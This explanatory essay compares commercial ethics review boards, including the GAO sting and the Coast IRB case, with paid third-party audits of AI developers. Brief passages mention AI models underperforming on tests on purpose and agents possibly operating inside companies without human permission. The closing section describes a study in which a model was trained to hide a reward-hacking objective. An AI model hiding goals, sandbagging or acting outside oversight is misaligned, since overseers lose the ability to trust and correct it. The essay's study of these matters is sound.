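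With a single review, there is no second board to catch a mistake. In GAO's test, two boards saw problems that the third had missed. GAO noted that institutions must now rely on outside boards but have no way to assess how well those boards protect subjects. Single review can also weaken oversight at trial sites. GAO interviewed five in-house boards at universities, hospitals and other institutions. Four of them took part in routine visits to research sites at their own institutions, but none of the four reported doing so when serving as the single board for another institution.

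### What GAO found in 2023

Senators Elizabeth Warren, Bernie Sanders and Sherrod Brown requested the GAO review. Their 2020 letter asked GAO to compare commercial boards with academic ones, according to Ropes & Gray's *The US Government Accountability Office Recommends Actions to Improve Federal Oversight* (2023). GAO instead described the market, the practices of 11 boards and the work of the federal inspectors, and did not rank the two kinds of board.

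Independent boards were only about 2 per cent of the roughly 2,300 active boards in 2021, but they reviewed 48 per cent of drug research, up from 25 per cent in 2012. University boards reviewed 42 per cent, and for the first time in the data they did not have the largest share. FDA officials thought the pandemic might have exaggerated the shift, because it disrupted research at universities and hospitals. The data come from forms that sponsors submit voluntarily. They exclude devices, so a trial like the one in GAO's test would not appear.

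The FDA and the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) both inspect the boards. Between fiscal years 2010 and 2021, the FDA completed 1,599 inspections, about 133 a year, and reached roughly 13 per cent of the organisations with boards annually. OHRP completed 88, about seven a year, and reached less than 1 per cent. OHRP described its inspections as more thorough. Its teams of eight to ten people examine 30 to 50 studies and watch the board meet, while FDA inspectors sample up to three protocols.

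Until 2018 the office was unsure whether it had authority over independent boards, and it did not routinely inspect them. The revised Common Rule confirmed that it did have authority. The office completed its first routine inspection of an independent board in 2022, 13 years after Coast closed, and found that the board had broken the rules.

The FDA gave its most serious grade, "official action indicated", in 4 per cent of its inspections. The figure was 7 per cent for independent boards and 10 per cent for boards attached to private organisations such as research foundations. When the FDA wrote to boards about serious violations, the most common problems were poor minutes and missing written procedures. It restricted the work of eight boards over the 12 years. The other office found violations by the board in 52 per cent of its routine inspections, but it counted violations of any size and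 imposed no restrictions.

Coast's history suggests that a mild inspection grade means little. The FDA had inspected it four times before the gel study, and after each of the first three inspections the agency asked only for voluntary corrections of minor faults. Coast said on its website that an FDA investigator had given it a "commendation", but Less told the committee that the agency does not give commendations.

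Both agencies use the number of studies a board reports to help decide which boards to inspect. GAO found that 96 organisations had entered identical figures for each of their boards, 301 boards in all. One organisation with eight boards had reported its combined total for each, so it appeared to review eight times as much research as it did. The Office for Human Research Protections did not check the figures.

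### The recommendations and federal capacity in 2026

GAO made four recommendations, and HHS agreed to all of them:

- the Office for Human Research Protections should make the study counts in the register accurate;
- the office should assess each year whether it makes enough routine inspections;
- the FDA should make the same annual assessment of its own inspections;
- the two agencies should consult outsiders on how to measure whether boards protect people, and then adopt suitable methods.

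In its draft, GAO had asked each agency to set a minimum number of inspections. The FDA objected that a quota would take inspectors away from inspecting researchers and sponsors, and GAO dropped the idea.

In May 2026 GAO still listed all four recommendations as open, although it counted the last two as partially addressed. The FDA's assessment, reported in May 2024, found that independent boards reviewed about half of the clinical research it regulates but made up less than 5 per cent of the boards it had chosen to inspect in the two latest fiscal years. The agency now plans to inspect every independent board at least once every five years. Doing the same for all boards would take more than 300 routine inspections a year, about three times as many as the agency could manage.

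The Office for Human Research Protections had about 21 staff when GAO reviewed it, including three or four in the division that checks compliance, and its budget had barely changed in eight years. The office aimed to do three or four routine inspections a year. In April 2024 HHS said it would take two to three years to put in place a new way of choosing which boards to inspect. GAO's latest entries, from mid-2024, record no increase in staff or money at either agency, but they do not show the agencies' capacity in 2025 and 2026.

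### Whether commercial boards are worse

None of this evidence shows that commercial boards review studies worse than university boards do. Much of it does not address the question directly, because GAO's category of independent boards includes non-profit ones.

The inspection results are some evidence against independent boards, but the FDA does not choose boards at random, and some inspections follow complaints. The worst results came from private organisations' in-house boards, which do not depend on outside customers in the same way. Older figures are also ambiguous. CenterWatch's *Coast IRB Receives FDA Warning Letter* estimated that independent boards received one or two warning letters a year and hospital and academic boards about six. One or two letters a year is a lot for so few independent boards, but their share of the letters roughly matches the quarter of drug research they were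 reviewing by 2012.

Independent boards are still faster. Two of them told GAO that final approval took about three weeks, while two in-house boards reported about 18 weeks. Universities may add a separate scientific review, so the difference does not necessarily mean that independent boards are careless. It is more worrying that only two of the six independent boards routinely visited research sites. The other boards in the sample did so more often, but GAO warned against generalising from 11 boards.

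There have been documented failures at university boards too. A 2015 survey of their members found that 25 per cent of those with a conflict of interest had voted on a study in which they had one, although federal rules forbid it. The Office for Human Research Protections found that the board at the University of Alabama at Birmingham had approved consent forms that left out foreseeable risks of a 22-site trial of oxygen levels for premature babies, including a higher risk of death in one group. AAHRPP had accredited the university in December 2007, while the trial was under way. The office put its enforcement on hold until it could write guidance on which risks a form must disclose, and it was still finishing that guidance in January 2023.

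In 2020 Holly Fernandez Lynch and Stephen Rosenfeld wrote about private equity and the quality of boards in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*. GAO cited them among the researchers who expected the single-board rules to send more work to independent boards, but not for any measured difference in quality. A systematic review that Lynch published with other colleagues the same year was one of four that found no validated measure of how well boards protect people. Without such a measure, no comparison can settle the dispute over commercial review, and its critics and defenders are little closer to agreement than in 2006.

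### Why quality is hard to measure

Injury counts are a poor measure of a board's quality, because a careful board that reviews dangerous cancer trials will see more injuries than a careless board that reviews surveys. Injuries also depend on the sponsor, the researchers and the hospital, so the board's contribution is hard to isolate. HHS considered a national database of harmful events when it revised the Common Rule, but dropped the idea after many commenters doubted that the results would be valid. Refusal rates are no better, because they leave out the studies that sponsors withdraw.

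Most boards therefore measure what is easy to count, such as speed, workload and customer satisfaction. Of the 11 boards GAO interviewed, one surveyed research subjects about their experience, and only at its own institution. The HHS inspector general called for better measures in 1998, as did a presidential commission in 2011. An HHS advisory committee issued recommendations in October 2023, and the two agencies then formed a working group and began collecting comments on the recommendations.

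GAO suggested auditing board meetings, surveying members and subjects, and giving boards mock protocols to see whether they notice the ethical problems. The last method resembles GAO's own 2008 test. Researchers could send the same flawed protocols to a random sample of commercial and university boards and compare how often each kind missed a serious danger. The results would cover only the first review of a study, not later supervision, but they would be more informative than inspecting minutes and written procedures. As of GAO's latest update, neither agency had put any of these methods into practice.

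## What the case suggests about paid AI audits and evaluations

Companies that build advanced AI also have outsiders examine their work. An AI evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. In a third-party AI audit, an outside body judges whether a system or its developer meets stated criteria, and others rely on that judgement. An ethics board's approval is the same kind of judgement, so the Coast case is more relevant to audits than to evaluations. Most outside scrutiny of the leading developers still consists of evaluations, although Illinois will require audits from 2028.

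### Who tests AI developers, and who pays

Two of the main private evaluators are METR, which studies what AI agents can do on their own, and Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both government bodies, also test some models before release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimated that specialist organisations of this kind had only a few hundred full-time staff working on the most advanced models. Their money came from philanthropy and payments by AI companies.

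Evaluators usually work under confidential contracts negotiated separately with each developer. The developer decides which models they see and for how long, and strongly influences what they publish. Most evaluators get no more access than an ordinary customer. They rarely have more than a few weeks to run their tests, and sometimes they have only days.

METR takes no money from AI companies. It is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office, and it refuses donations from employees of the leading developers. This policy has probably become stricter, because METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in an undated fundraising post (*ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*) that METR would accept such donations within limits. However, developers give METR free use of their models, which Barnes listed among its conflicting incentives.

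METR also needs the developers' consent to study anything they have not released. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it examine their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started operating on a small scale without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made such an operation very hard to stop.

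The companies could not veto that report, which was an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements. But any of them could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its information, and could remove non-public details. METR acknowledged that its need for good relations had influenced these terms and which redactions it contested. It also left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on its conclusions. An evaluator that refuses fees can therefore still depend on the company it evaluates. Coast, similarly, did not charge for its review of GAO's fake study, which it approved.

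The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) campaigns for audits that go deeper than these evaluations. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched it in January 2026 on the principle that AI companies should not "grade their own homework", according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). The Decoder reported that AVERI had raised $7.5 million, some of it from AI company employees, whose money METR would now refuse.

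Brundage and colleagues proposed four levels of audit. At the lowest, auditors spend a few weeks or months on a particular system and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, which is not yet feasible, they could detect deliberate deception by a company with ample resources. Brundage and colleagues also want standard contracts, public disclosure of financial ties, and an oversight body that can inspect auditors and revoke their credentials. They would let private firms conduct audits under public supervision, because governments struggle to hire enough experts.

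### Audit laws in Illinois and California

Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require independent audits of large AI developers. Each developer must hire an outside auditor every year, starting in January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor must have technical expertise in AI safety and must assess the developer's compliance with the law and its internal controls (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). California and New York have similar AI safety laws but don't require independent audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

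The Illinois auditor will have stronger rights than most evaluators have now. The developer must hand over all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it has published, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The auditor must not have a financial interest in the developer, according to a summary of the law by the technology supplier Carahsoft. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days and send them to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. But the developer hires the auditor, so the ban on financial interests evidently does not cover the audit fee.

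The law also requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards, but Brundage and colleagues found in January 2026 that no sufficiently detailed criteria for auditing advanced AI were generally accepted. Unless someone writes such criteria by 2028, auditors may mainly check whether a developer has the required documents and follows its own policies, a weakness that the accreditation of ethics boards also has.

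California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, proposed that the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers. Certification would be voluntary and would give a developer some protection in lawsuits over injuries. This would be stricter than the system for IRBs, which no agency licenses, because the attorney general could withdraw approval from a body that lost its independence. But developers would choose among the approved bodies, giving those bodies a reason to compete by being lenient.

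### How well the comparison with Coast holds up

No published work on AI auditing appears to discuss Coast by name. Existing work compares AI oversight with IRBs in general, and mostly considers the boards' scope and powers. *ESR* (2021), which describes a university programme that tied ethics review of AI research to grant applications, notes that most AI research falls outside an IRB's remit. *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2024), an interview study, finds that IRBs are insufficient on their own for managing AI in companies and other organisations. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) recommends giving AI reviewers a veto like an IRB's, and warns that institutional interests may capture a board. That warning fits a university board under pressure from its own university better than a company like Coast. Brundage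 and colleagues drew their lessons from other industries, including aviation, food safety and financial auditing.

The closest parallel with Coast is that the company under review chooses the reviewer. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) warns that developers may pick auditors especially favourable to them. Control over publication adds to the problem. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of HireVue, a hiring-software company that commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA and controlled how the results were released. An Illinois developer that disliked its auditor's findings could hire a different auditor the next year. The published summaries would at least record the change, whereas a sponsor could move a study from one IRB to another without telling either.

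There is less evidence that AI auditors compete on speed, as Coast did. Evaluators do work in a hurry, but that is because developers give them access shortly before a release. The Illinois law could lead auditors to compete on speed by creating customers who must buy an audit every year, whether or not they want a thorough one.

AI auditors also rely on their clients' documents, much as Coast relied on a false clearance number. At the second of AVERI's four levels, auditors would reproduce some of a company's tests but would still assume that the company was not actively deceiving them. Even evaluators who test a model directly may have trouble confirming which model they are testing. Brundage and colleagues reported that providers sometimes switch to a weaker version without notice when their systems are overloaded.

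GAO's fictitious review board advertised its registration as "HHS approved", and AI companies can make similar use of limited tests. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, claimed to be "100% accurate across all demographic groups" under a method developed by the American Civil Liberties Union. Raji and colleagues objected that this did not address the legal and ethical challenges to how Clearview had collected its photographs. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports omit the auditors' conflicts of interest and level of access. Without this information, readers often cannot judge how much a test is worth. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* argues that outside evaluations have ended up helping the companies they were supposed to restrain.

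### FrontierMath and New York's hiring law

In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models. OpenAI had paid for the problems, but Epoch did not disclose this until 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 per cent of them. Epoch's contract with OpenAI had prevented it from disclosing the funding sooner, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know who was funding the work. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, under a verbal agreement not to train on them. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, admitted in January 2025 that Epoch should have been more open.

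When Epoch tested the public version of o3 on FrontierMath in April 2025, the model solved about 10 per cent of the problems. OpenAI had announced its higher score for a different version of the model, with more computing power and an earlier set of problems, so the gap does not show that the company cheated. FrontierMath is a benchmark, not an audit, and nobody has shown that the funding distorted the questions. But outsiders first read OpenAI's score as a result on an independent test, without knowing that the company had paid for the test and could see most of the answers.

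New York City's Local Law 144 is an early law requiring AI audits. Since July 2023, the city has enforced its requirement that employers who use certain automated hiring tools obtain a bias audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor compares how the tool treats applicants of different sexes and races, but the law sets no pass mark. Consultancies such as ORCAA and BABL AI sell help with compliance, according to *AI auditing* (2024).

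Few employers seem to have published audit reports or the notices that the law requires for applicants. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 reports and 13 notices. The low count does not prove that the other employers broke the law, because the law covers only tools that heavily influence a hiring decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do.

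In December 2025 the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published a review of the city's enforcement. The responsible department had received only two complaints in about two years, and helpline operators misdirected three-quarters of the test calls made by the comptroller's staff. The department had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. New York's main problem was therefore that many employers could avoid an audit altogether, rather than that auditors were lenient. A drug company cannot avoid ethics review in this way if it wants to run a lawful trial.

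### Where AI evaluation differs

Coast could not have examined Adhesiabloc, because the gel did not exist. An AI evaluator can usually test the system itself, which is a considerable advantage over reading a protocol. In testing before release, the British and American institutes have found safety problems that developers then fixed. But a model may deliberately perform badly on a test. Developers also often decline to promise that they will not train on an evaluator's questions, and such training would make later results unreliable.

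Most AI evaluators also have no veto over releases. A careless evaluation therefore doesn't remove a legal barrier, as Coast's approval helped to do, but a developer may still release a model that a careful evaluator found dangerous. A veto like the one proposed in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* would let evaluators stop such releases. It would also make a lenient evaluator much more valuable to a developer, which would increase the commercial pressure that critics of paid ethics review worry about.

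AI evaluators also have few potential clients. Financial regulators often consider an auditor's independence threatened once a single client supplies 10 or 15 per cent of the firm's fees. METR has worked with five large developers. An audit firm that earned all its income equally from five such companies would get 20 per cent from each. Brundage and colleagues concede that AI may need a higher limit, or that audit firms may need other kinds of work. This dependence on a few clients could make paid AI auditors more vulnerable than Coast, which reviewed studies for many sponsors. The shortage of qualified auditors offsets this a little, since a developer that dismisses one may struggle to find another.

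### Auditors the company does not choose

The best evidence on separating auditors from the companies that pay them comes from Gujarat, India, where the state required certain industrial plants to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo et al., 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial with 473 plants. Some plants continued to hire their own auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Technicians repeated a random sample of the measurements, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended partly on their accuracy.

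Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, when the true figure was 59 per cent. Auditors in the new system were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a plant met the standard. The plants they audited cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average.

The Gujarat trial is much stronger evidence than the Coast case that dependence on clients corrupts reviewers, because the plants that got the new system were chosen at random. It does not show which of the changes mattered most, since the researchers introduced them together. The Strange Loop Canon blog post *Who Audits the Auditors?* calls the trial a great analogy for AI auditing. One weakness of the analogy is that AI auditors have no agreed limit for most dangers and often no agreed way to measure them, whereas technicians in Gujarat could measure the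 same chimney again and compare the result with a legal limit.

For AI, *Outsider Oversight* recommends that a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditors, or that a central fund pay them. Brundage and colleagues list insurers, an industry levy and business customers as other possible sources of money. They don't recommend any of these yet because there is little evidence on how well they work, but they want progress towards an alternative by the end of 2026.

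Cost is a weak objection for the largest developers. Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that a basic audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, the next level $1 million or more, and the most demanding level several million dollars a year. Repeating a sample of the work, as in Gujarat, would add to these costs. They acknowledge that a small company might give up on a product if it had to pay for an audit.

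The shortage of experts is a more serious difficulty. Random assignment works only if there are enough competent auditors, and many specialists own shares in AI companies. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) adds that public appointment could cause delays and reduce the supply of audits. Public appointment also would not remove every conflict, because an appointed auditor might still sell the developer other services.

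Developers can also object that an auditor they did not choose might leak their secrets or pass information to a competitor. Some auditors would need security clearances. Evaluators already deal with some of these practical problems. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, the strictest of which keeps information from most of METR's staff. Financial auditors also routinely see sensitive information about competing companies.

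### Planting a flaw in a model

GAO tested review boards by giving them a study with known faults, and researchers have tested AI auditing in a similar way. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden aim. The aim was to get high scores from the automated system that rates a model's answers during training, including by exploiting that system's supposed quirks. One of these was giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so the model added chocolate where it did not belong. Four teams who did not know the aim then had three days to find it.

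The three teams that succeeded could examine the model's internal workings and its training data, while the fourth, which failed, could only send the model questions and read its answers. With so few teams, this does not prove that access made the difference, but most outside evaluators today have about as little access as the fourth team. The result suggests that a competent and honest auditor could miss a serious problem if the developer restricts access.

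The teams knew that the model was hiding something, whereas Coast, Fox and Argus thought they were reviewing an ordinary study. The experiment therefore tested what auditors can find when they look hard, while GAO's test showed how reviewers behave in their normal work. The planted aim may have been easier or harder to find than one that arises by accident.

A closer counterpart to GAO's test would submit a flawed model for a commercial audit without warning the auditor. This would take weeks of scarce experts' time, and it would probably need a developer's help, since few others could build a convincing model and the records to go with it. If the developer chose the flaw, it could pick one that its preferred auditor was likely to find. An oversight body could prevent this by choosing the flaw, but the developer would have to trust that body with the model and training data.
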